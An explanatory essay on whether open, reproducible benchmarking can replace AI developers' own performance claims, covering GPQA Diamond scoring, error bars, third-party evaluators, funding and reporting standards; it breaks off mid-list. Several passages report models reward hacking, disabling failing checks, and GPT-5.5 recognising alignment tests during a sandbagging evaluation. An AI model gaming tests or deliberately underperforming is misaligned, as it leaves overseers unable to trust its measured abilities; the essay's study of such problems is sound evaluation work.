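# Can Reproducible Open Benchmarking Replace AI Developers' Own Performance Claims?

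## What stands behind a reported AI benchmark score?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Companies usually publish a list of benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and regulators who don't run tests themselves rely on those lists. A score is a first-party result if it comes from the model's own developer and a third-party result if it comes from anyone else. Developer attestation is a wider term for any statement by a developer about how its model performed, whatever evidence comes with it.

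The proposed alternative is open benchmarking, in which the questions, code and settings are public and anyone with the means can run the tests without asking the developer. Whether that could work depends first on what goes into a score. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, is a good example because it is about as simple as a benchmark gets and many teams have described how they run it.

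### The test

The full GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A") set has 448 questions, which specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields got 34% right, with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question, while people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the right field got 65%. The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

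GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a table of third-party scores, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that the best models now score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

### From a question to a percentage

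One of the questions is which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell apart two quantum states that last 10^-9 and 10^-8 seconds. The energy of a state that lasts 10^-9 seconds is uncertain by a little under a millionth of an electronvolt, so only the largest option, 10^-4 electronvolts, is large enough.

A model receives each question inside a prompt, the full text of the request, and testers write their prompts differently. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* is a ready-made version of the test for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Its sample prompt requires the model to reply with only the word "ANSWER" and a letter. *GPQA Diamond*, from the model-testing company Vals AI, has the model reason step by step and then finish with a set sentence. The order of the options also differs. The right answer to the quantum question is A in the Inspect Evals sample, and C or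 D in the two Vals AI samples.

A harness is the software that gives a model the tasks, collects its answers and scores them. *Epoch AI GPQA implementation (based on inspect_evals)*, published by the GitHub user tadamcz, is a harness for GPQA Diamond that is only a few dozen lines long. It downloads the questions from a public repository, shuffles each question's four options and records which letter marks the correct one. It then puts the question and options into a template, sends the result to the model, looks for a letter in the reply and compares it with the correct letter. It runs through the whole set sixteen times.

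Where the request goes depends on the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produced, and run the model themselves. Other models stay on the machines of the developer or a hosting company, and outsiders send requests to them through an online interface called an API. Many testers also use an API for open-weight models so they don't need the hardware to run them.

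The tester also has to choose the settings of the run, which can change the score. Besides the prompt, these include the temperature (how random the choice of each next word is), the reasoning effort (how much working the model does before it answers), the maximum length of the reply in tokens (word fragments), and the number of attempts. In the results table of *simple-evals*, OpenAI's own published harness, the model o3 gets 78.6% on GPQA at low reasoning effort and 83.4% at high.

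A token limit can distort a score much more. *The Metanym Game* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of benchmark, includes a run of GPQA Diamond for comparison. The first pass capped replies at 2,048 tokens, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82 of 198, or 41%. Only 13 of its replies gave wrong answers. The other 103 had no readable answer, many because the cap had cut them off before the last line, and the harness counted each one as an error. Of the 95 readable answers, 86% were correct. The experimenters then raised the cap to 8,192 tokens and reran the questions that had no readable answer, which left 13 unreadable.

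Even a complete reply needs interpreting. Vals AI searches each one for a few fixed phrases, such as "answer is" followed by the correct letter in brackets. As printed, the pattern would miss a correct answer given without brackets. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests, found that three older models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, well below the score expected from guessing, because they did not put their answers in the required form. Failing to follow the format is a real shortcoming, but it is different from not knowing physics.

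GPQA Diamond doesn't need a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. Tests of programming or office work usually do, so two testers' setups can also differ in the scaffold they use.

### How exact is the average?

The last step is to divide the number of right answers by 198. Each question is therefore worth about half a percentage point. On Vals AI's final table the leader has 95.45% and the runner-up 95.20%, a gap of half a question. (Vals AI puts the questions in two ways, with and without worked examples, which is presumably how halves arise.)

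To say what such gaps are worth one needs a measure of chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions that somebody might have written. The score on the draw is then an estimate of the score on the pool. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in that estimate, and if the harness marks each answer simply right or wrong, it is

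SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For a score of 80% on GPQA Diamond this gives √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, about 5.6 points, so it runs from roughly 74% to 86%. The formula assumes that the questions are independent of one another. It also makes precision expensive, since halving the error takes four times as many questions.

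Running the test again helps only up to a point. Miller splits the variance, which is the square of the standard error, into two parts. If the model answers every question K times and the tester averages the marks,

variance = ( V_questions + V_answers / K ) / n

V_questions is the variation in difficulty between questions, and V_answers is the randomness in the model's replies to the same question. Repeating questions reduces only V_answers. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

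If two teams put the same 198 questions to the same model, only the randomness of its replies should separate their results, so their scores should agree more closely than 5.6 points either way would suggest. Someone who wants to know how good the model is at graduate science also has to allow for luck in the choice of questions. Scores on the same questions can still vary widely, though. Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and got averages between 74% and 80%. It also saw similar variation with the same implementation.

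*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Reproducing, replicating and measuring the right thing

Researchers use the terms "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently. ACM, the main professional society in computing, defines them in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). A second team reproduces a result if it gets the same measurement with the original authors' materials, and replicates it if it does so with its own. Before 2020, ACM used the two words the other way round. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) notes that research communities still contradict one another on the definitions, and the paper itself mostly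 uses the words interchangeably.

Running another team's GPQA code on the same model with the same settings checks whether that team reported its run correctly, while writing a new prompt and new code for extracting the model's answers tests whether the score depends on those choices. For trust, though, who runs the test matters more than whose code they use. Independent replication, in the broad sense, means that people who do not answer to the developer run the test again, using any harness. A result is reproducible if its publisher has released enough material and settings for others to run the same test again, even if nobody has done so.

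Most models answer somewhat differently each time, so a replication cannot be expected to produce identical output. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) proposes that the checking team set a margin in advance, for instance two standard deviations around the reported average, and count the replication as a success if the new figure falls within it.

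Even if all of this goes perfectly, the test may not measure anything useful. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the quality of interest, such as reasoning ability. Of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53% offered some evidence of construct validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. One benchmark, BBQ-accuracy, is supposed to measure social bias, but its ranking of the models resembled those from reasoning tests more than those from other bias tests. Outsiders could reproduce the published BBQ-accuracy scores every time and still be wrong about which model is less biased.

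Contamination, a model's exposure to test questions or answers in training or during the test, can make a score misleading in a similar way. The score is correct and repeatable, but part of it may come from what the model had already seen. GPQA is at risk because its questions are public. Epoch AI makes visitors solve a CAPTCHA before they can open its test records, to keep the questions away from programs that gather training text. Some benchmark makers go further and keep a private test set so that developers cannot train on the questions, but then outsiders cannot see them either.

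### Five grades of evidence

How far open testing could substitute for a developer's word depends on what outsiders have in their hands. Five grades are worth keeping apart.

1. The developer states a score and gives nothing else. There is no substitute at this grade, only belief or disbelief. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that for a model its developer never releases, no other figures exist. Bare numbers also travel. OpenAI's table in *simple-evals* includes reported scores for Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and lists the prompt behind each as "unknown".

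2. The developer publishes the score together with its settings and, at best, its code. OpenAI did this with *simple-evals* until July 2025, when it stopped adding new models. Readers can now judge the method for themselves and may notice an odd prompt or a lenient scoring rule. For the run itself they still have only the developer's word.

3. A third party runs the test through the API. Epoch AI does so with documented settings, sixteen times over for most models on GPQA Diamond, and lets readers inspect the replies. An outsider's figure can now take the place of the developer's. The tester sees only what goes into the API and what comes out, however, and has to assume that the model behind it is the one on the label.

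4. A third party runs an open-weight model on machines it controls and publishes the logs. Epoch AI's record of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model, on GPQA Diamond gives an idea of such logs: Epoch AI stores the prompt, the reply and the mark for every question. With the parameters and the logs both public, a doubter can repeat the run without anyone's permission. For that one test, the substitution is complete.

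5. An auditor works inside the company, with access to unreleased models, training data or internal test records. This can settle matters that no outside run can reach, such as whether the test questions were in the training data. The public cannot repeat the audit, though. The auditor's word replaces the developer's, and a good deal then hangs on who chose the auditor and who pays.

The grades rank access, not accuracy. In December 2025 Inspect Evals listed OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 65.2% on GPQA Diamond, while Vals AI has it at 86.6%. Both are third-party results on the same 198 questions. The gap is far too wide to be chance, and neither tester explains it. Developers' own scores are not always inflated. When Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own, most were close.

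Any reported score raises the questions of whether outsiders can check it and whether it means what readers take it to mean. Better access mainly helps with the first, and even a flawless rerun may do nothing to answer the second.

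## Why should outside testing replace a developer's word, and what is said against it?

The strong claim for outside testing of AI models is that outsiders' results should replace the developers' own. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of a leading coding benchmark, argues that third parties should run every evaluation that a developer reports with a new model, using a standard method. The weaker claim is that developers may keep publishing their own scores if each one comes with the means to check it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes such a norm: "no leaderboard without an audit trail".

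Four arguments are common in this debate, and they do not all support the same claim.

### Developers gain from high scores

In a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A good deal of money depends on the grades. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which benchmark scores had become a routine input to choosing a model. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe a loop in which investors also favour high scorers, which makes a high score worth still more. (They build the loop into a simulation, so it is an assumption of their work and not a finding.)

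Changing the prompt and temperature moved gpt-oss's score by six points in Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond. A developer could therefore try several reasonable settings, publish the best result, and gain a few points without making a false statement.

Developers' motive to inflate their scores is not evidence that they do, though. They also use the scores themselves, and would make bad decisions if the scores were wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) cites sound deployment and safety decisions as a reason to measure capabilities accurately. On a test of dangerous abilities, such as help with making weapons, developers may even have an incentive to score low, because a low score makes the model easier to release. Still, a motive to inflate scores is enough reason to check developers' figures.

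### Developers choose which scores to show

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded which benchmarks eleven large developers highlighted in their release announcements during 2025. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, covers 231 benchmarks and 139 model releases, 112 of which came with at least one benchmark. Of the benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most frequent was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. It appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, while the tenth most frequent appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. A buyer comparing two announcements may therefore find few tests in common.

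Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding benchmark. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Thirty-six of the benchmarks were wholly or partly created by a developer that used them to test its own model. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own.

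The study covers one year and leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents that often accompany a release, so a score missing from an announcement may have appeared in the model card. Some of the fragmentation also has innocent causes, since the releases include models for different purposes and 28.1% of the benchmarks came out in 2025, too late for the earlier releases to use them.

Choosing which scores to publish can mislead readers even when every score is accurate. Suppose two companies have equally good models and run the same twenty benchmarks on them. By chance, each model will come out ahead on about ten. If each company publishes only its wins, each model will look clearly better in its own company's announcement, and an outsider who reruns the published tests will largely confirm both sets of results.

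Rerunning published scores therefore does not prevent selection. To prevent it, either someone other than the developer has to choose the tests, or the developer has to commit to a list before it sees any results. Even what the strong claim proposes, as *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* sets it out, would only partly solve this problem. The auditor would have to publish whatever it found, but the developer would still tell the auditor which evaluations to run, and would often know from its own trials how they were likely to come out.

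### Buyers and governments need figures produced in one way

Even when developers report the same benchmark, they often run it differently. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must write code to resolve a real bug report or change request from an open-source project, and the project's own tests check the result. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500, dropped the planning tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs, and for Opus 4.7 it averaged five. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks. A model that solves 80% of those 477 could score from 76% to 81% on the full set, depending on how it does on the other 23.

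The essay attributes this to the chaos of the weeks before a launch, not to deception. If a technical fault spoils a few of ten planned runs, the team may report five rather than start again.

Governments have begun to ask for more uniform practice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers guidance for third-party evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, which expects businesses and governments to need good measurements when they decide how to adopt AI. In the United States, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the federal standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST has also started to test models itself on unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model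 Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

"In one way" is harder to define than it looks. The international network wants evaluators to score answers by the same rules, but it does not require identical prompts and settings. A prompt that suits a model badly is a poor test of what the model can do. Equal treatment could therefore mean giving two models identical instructions or making an equal effort to bring out the best in each, and the two approaches might rank the models differently.

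This argument supports a shared procedure, whether developers or outsiders run the tests. Outsiders don't automatically share one, as the gap between Inspect Evals' and Vals AI's scores for GPT-5.1 shows. Developers could also agree on common methods among themselves, a stopgap suggested in the essay.

The essay cites two precedents, which support different claims. Euro NCAP has published independent crash-test ratings of new cars since 1997. Carmakers at first said the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. This precedent supports the strong claim, because an outside body produces the figure. The other precedent, financial auditing, is much closer to the weaker claim, because the company draws up its own accounts and an outsider checks them against common rules.

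### Errors come to light only if others can look

Developers can make mistakes in good faith. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as a benefit of outside assessment. The recent history of coding benchmarks is a good test of this argument because the faults were in the tests themselves.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported flawed tests and tasks that had leaked into training data, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

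OpenAI could examine the SWE-Bench Pro tasks because they were public. OpenAI sells its own models, so in this case the openness of the test mattered more than the independence of the examiner. OpenAI also reported that its model GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)". As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI disclosed nothing about what that benchmark contains or how it was vetted, so nobody outside the company can check it for similar faults.

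Finding an error does not ensure that anyone acts on it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark of very hard academic questions, and found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. According to Baack and colleagues, more than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in the 2025 announcements came after that review.

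Ganhotra's audit trail is meant to keep such findings attached to the score. It would contain:

- an account of how people reviewed the benchmark by hand and what they removed;
- any requirements that the tests enforce but the tasks do not state, such as a particular name for a function;
- the steps taken to limit leakage;
- the uncertainty that remains;
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

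The same rule would apply to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's two reversals would not have met it. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published its finding about SWE-Bench Pro without the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders could not recalculate scores on only the sound tasks.

Nearly everything on the list is about the test. To let readers check the run as well, the developer would have to publish the run's settings and records.

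### What developers know and outsiders do not

One of the advantages developers have as testers is that they know how to get the best performance out of their models, a task evaluators call elicitation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated hacking exercises when the software around it condensed earlier work, which kept important details available as the task grew longer. In similar exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An outside tester with a small budget and only basic software around the model could therefore publish a score that is reproducible but much too low.

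However, developers can share this knowledge with evaluators, and OpenAI says it is giving them specific guidance. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* also suggests that an auditor could run a model twice, once with the company's own tools and once with a standard set, and publish both scores. The score from the standard set may be more useful to some buyers, since they won't have the developer's expertise either.

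Outside testers also catch scores that are too high. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, estimates the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. It first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

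Developers' second advantage is time, because they can test a model for weeks before anyone else has access, and buyers want figures on the day it comes out. The essay proposes that developers give auditors access at least a week before release, though its author admits that it is not easy to verify that the tested version matches the released one. The workload would also be heavy, since the 112 releases with highlighted benchmarks in Benchmarking-Cultures-25 average about one every three days, from only eleven developers. Access is less of a problem after release, since 104 of the 139 models were open-weight or fully open-source.

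Developers also see things that outsiders do not. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But OpenAI had also chosen to share the model's reasoning traces, the records of its working, and in 52% of the samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment. An evaluator with only the answers would have seen the reassuring result and missed those signs.

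In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, described three roles for outside assessors. The first is confirmation, in which assessors check the developer's own work by rerunning important tests, reviewing the methods, or examining the reasoning from results to conclusions. The second is robustness, in which they test the same safety claims with methods they choose, including attempts to break the model's safeguards. The third is supplementation, in which they provide expertise or staff the developer lacks, for instance in biosecurity.

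The Forum accepts that reruns can expose mistakes in the original test or unexpected sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. It also stresses that assessors may need a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation, and that some of the details may be trade secrets. Openness about methods could also help others reproduce dangerous capabilities. UK AISI notes this risk but considers it less likely to matter for public benchmarks.

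The Forum thinks outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them. This objection to the strong claim is weaker than it sounds, because the Forum's report covers safety assessments and expressly excludes general performance evaluations. The Forum is also defending internal testing, which developers need for their own decisions and could keep even if somebody else produced the published figures, just as carmakers still run their own crash tests. A more serious problem for supporters of outside testing is that, by the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply they look.

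### What OpenAI asks of evaluators

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, sets out what outside evaluators should report. They should first say what kind of claim their test can support, because each kind needs a different setup. To show what a model can do at its best, the evaluator should use the tools and budget that a capable user would have. To compare models, it should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use either one scaffold for all of them or a set chosen in advance. To test safeguards, it should mount the strongest attack that the assumed adversary could manage. (OpenAI uses "harness" for everything around the model, including the scaffold.)

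The report should then describe the tasks, the model and its reasoning setting, the tools and safeguards, the elicitation methods, and the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money. OpenAI allows exceptions for security and confidentiality. Evaluators should also explain how they checked for things that distort scores: reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken tasks, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

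These demands are reasonable, and evaluators could just as reasonably make them of developers. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI reports many of its own results without saying how many runs it did or how it carried them out. Holding developers to OpenAI's list could satisfy much of the weaker claim.

OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent, so that they don't test only a stripped-down version. That is sensible for OpenAI's models, but the playbook also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared scaffold for comparing different companies' coding agents. This second recommendation needs more care. According to the essay, some people argue that developers train their models to work well with particular tools. If so, a scaffold built by one competitor could favour that competitor's models, a possibility the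 playbook does not discuss.

### Who pays the evaluators

Outside testing is expensive and testers are often short of money, according to guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guidance leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. The Frontier Model Forum lists sustainable funding among the things the field still has to develop.

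Epoch AI's *Funders* reports that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, has given Epoch AI about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026 and a separate $600,000 for computing in July. Epoch AI also does paid work for companies whose models it scores. It says it evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, and that it developed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath for OpenAI and later audited its data. It also holds some semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Epoch AI says it considers editorial independence when choosing partners, and it promises to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry.

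METR is stricter about funding. It relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But developers do give it "significant free tokens" to use their models. METR's leader, Elizabeth Barnes, has acknowledged that this free access is a source of conflicting incentives (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). An evaluator that takes no money from developers could still lose free access if it displeased one of them.

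Such ties matter most when nobody else can repeat the test, as with an unreleased model that only one evaluator has seen.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite as a warning the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books and ignored signs of fraud. They add that an assessor may own shares in an AI company or hope for a job there. They propose a common fund, to which each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. By their estimate, that would be $10 million to $50 million per company, so one contribution at the upper end would be about twice Epoch AI's largest grant. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would have to rotate between companies. Because a developer could still refuse an assessor access to its model,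 Koivula and Tlaie also ask for guaranteed access and for sanctions against companies that retaliate.

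## What must be published before others can rerun a test, and how much of it is?

Outsiders can often get a new score for a model without its developer's help, but checking the developer's own score requires a full account of the original run. Without that account, outsiders who get a lower score can't tell whether the developer exaggerated, one side made a mistake, or the two used different settings.

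Outsiders also need such accounts to check their own work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises third-party evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's scores or other published ones. A large gap may mean that a hosting company is running a faulty copy of the model. But if the developer published only a score, the gap could just as well come from a difference in prompts.

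### Rerunning a question-and-answer test

To repeat somebody's run of a test like GPQA Diamond, an outsider needs:

- The questions and the answer key, in the version that the tester used. Testers sometimes run only part of a set, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Without this information, two scores may cover different questions.
- The exact model and the company that hosted it. A name such as "GPT-4" covers several releases. Hosting companies may also limit how much text a model can take in, or store its parameters less precisely to save memory, and the network warns that the same model can then differ materially in what it can do.
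- The full prompt, including any worked examples. Otherwise the outsider has to invent one, and cannot tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the wording.
- The temperature, reasoning effort and token limit. Someone who saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's 41% in *The Metanym Game*, but not the low token limit behind it, would have taken it for a weak model.
- The scoring rule. On a multiple-choice test this is the code that finds the chosen letter in the reply. If another model marks free-text answers, the outsider needs that model's version and instructions, since a stricter marker gives lower scores.
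- The number of attempts at each question and the way the tester combined them.

The last item can matter more than all the others. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt, and the tester allows five attempts. If the tester averages the attempts, the expected score is 60%. If a question counts as solved when at least three of the five answers are right, the expected score is 68%. If one right answer is enough, it is 99%.

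A tester can supply most of this by publishing the harness, labelled with the exact version of the code, and the logs. Unlike settings alone, logs of every reply let an outsider mark the answers again without paying for a new run, even after the developer has withdrawn the model.

The network also wants testers to record the settings they tried and rejected. If a developer adjusts its prompt until the score on the final questions stops rising, that score will overstate the model's ability. The network's rule of thumb is to make such adjustments on 70–80% of the questions and to take the final score from the other 20–30%. On a small test, this makes the final score much less precise. GPQA Diamond would have about 50 of its 198 questions left for the final score, which at a score of 80% doubles the standard error from 2.8 to 5.7 percentage points.

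Even with a complete account of the test and a temperature of zero, a model's replies can vary, for instance because of how hosting companies batch requests.

### Rerunning an agent test

In an agent test, the model works through a task in many steps, using tools and often changing files. To rerun the test, an outsider needs everything on the list above and several more items.

Developers must publish the scaffold and its tools before others can rerun a test. For example, rerunning Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified without Anthropic's planning tool would not test Anthropic's claim.

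The outsider also needs a copy of the environment (the files and software the model could use) and has to know whether the model had internet access. The network lists ways in which models score without solving the task: they look up answers online, find solution files left in the environment, or disable the checks that their work fails. An outsider who unknowingly closes one of these loopholes may get a much lower score and wrongly conclude that the developer made up its figure.

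Limits on tokens, steps, time and money determine when the model has to stop. A bigger token budget can raise performance considerably, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, so a score published without the budget is hard to interpret and even harder to repeat.

Finally, testers have to decide which runs count. Leaving out successes that came from reward hacking cut METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 by about half. Testers also need a rule for runs that crash. If one team repeats them and another counts them as failures, their scores will differ even when the model does equally well for both.

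### How much of this is on record

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to count what is missing. The researchers started from Every Eval Ever, a common format for test results with a public database. Its results come from programs that convert the output of popular harnesses, automatic copying of leaderboards, and user contributions. The researchers matched different names for the same model or benchmark, then added benchmark descriptions that a language model had compiled from papers and data repositories. In June 2026 the collection held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations.

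They then checked each entry, meaning one combination of a model, a benchmark and a scoring measure, for a minimal set of fields. For an ordinary test, these are only the temperature and the token limit. For an agent test, they also include the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits.

Of 50,461 entries, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one required field. The token limit was missing from 95.6% of entries and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent entry had an evaluation plan or limits. Results for well-known models were no more complete. Of the 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, 202 lacked the temperature, the token limit or both.

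Developers' entries were less complete than third parties'. The database had results from both groups for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, third parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields for these pairs, and developers had filled in 0.0%.

One record in the paper comes from Writer, a company that ran the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond. The model got 167 of the 198 questions right. The record contains the score to sixteen decimal places, the name and version of Writer's harness, and the location of the questions, but the space for the settings is empty.

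Such gaps may overstate how much testers leave unpublished, because Reuel and colleagues count a field as missing if it is blank in the database, even if the tester published the value somewhere else. For example, a program that copies a leaderboard may collect the scores but miss a page of settings next to them. The researchers call the gaps "properties of the public reporting record", but their method cannot establish that. Someone would have to check a sample of the original reports.

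The 0.0% for developers needs particular caution. It means that practically none of the developers' results in those pairs had either setting on record, yet some developers publish settings, as OpenAI did with *simple-evals* until July 2025. The figure may reflect how developers' scores reach the database as much as what developers disclose.

The median benchmark has only 10.7% of its documentation, or 3 of the 28 fields in the researchers' scheme, mainly because most benchmarks did not yet have a compiled description in the database. Only 211 of the 635 had one. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. The median is therefore little evidence of how well the benchmarks' makers had documented them.

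The collection is also incomplete and leans towards English-language benchmarks and the largest models. On the other hand, the minimal set is too lenient. It omits the prompt and the reasoning effort, so an outsider might be unable to repeat even the 1,763 entries that passed. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the study does show that someone who relies on the best public collection of results will almost never find enough information there to repeat one.

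### Scores copied from other reports

A related problem is that developers often take comparison scores from other reports instead of rerunning the models themselves. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models, randomly sampled from the 64 that a widely used software library links to. Most such reports compare the new model with older ones. In 8 of the 40, the developer had rerun all the comparison models under one setup. In 22, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports. Only 8 of the 40 included any test by a third party.

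When a table includes copied scores whose settings are unknown, a new model's three-point lead over an older one may be due to differences in the models, the prompts or the token limits. Developers sometimes have to copy scores because they cannot run a competitor's model. Türkoğlu proposes that they at least mark which scores they copied.

The report on Mistral 7B, a French open-weight model, is one of the better examples. The developer reran every comparison model with its own software, which removes differences in method but also puts the developer in charge of testing its rivals.

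Language models did the coding for this review, and no person has checked the results. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each report separately, a third model settled their disagreements, and a program checked that every supporting quotation existed. The first two models agreed well on these points, with a kappa between 0.73 and 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce). Nine of the reports date from 2020 to 2022, so the sample does not reflect only current practice. It also excludes 80 model designs whose documentation links to no paper, and these are probably worse documented. The review gives no count of reports that stated a temperature or token limit, so it cannot show how many of the blanks in *Evaluation Cards* are real.

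### What the reporting standards ask for

There is no shortage of advice on what to publish, but almost all of it is voluntary.

In the United States, the main document is NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST released it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guide covers the choice of benchmark, the running of the test, and the analysis and reporting of results, for agents as well as plain language models. NIST wrote it for developers and companies that use AI as well as for outside testers. It describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. A final version does not seem to have appeared: the international network was still citing the draft in July. NIST has meanwhile moved on to other kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which came out in November, opened another draft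 for comment, with a deadline of 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the improvement in what people can do when they have an AI system's help.)

The international network's guidance, finished in July 2026, builds on NIST's draft and gives detailed instructions for reruns. Evaluators should record the model version, the hosting company, the exact code version and all relevant settings, and keep full logs of the model's work and of any grading by another model. Developers who followed these instructions would remove most of the obstacles to a rerun. But the network wrote them for third-party evaluators, whose entries in *Evaluation Cards* were already fuller than developers' entries, and it mostly asks evaluators to record these details rather than publish them.

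The guidance also does not cover agent tests, though many of its practices apply to them. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next round of work.

STREAM is a standard for developers' reports on dangerous capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its first version covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. A report that meets the standard includes:

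- the number and type of questions, with an example and the grading method;
- the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques that testers used to get the best performance out of the model;
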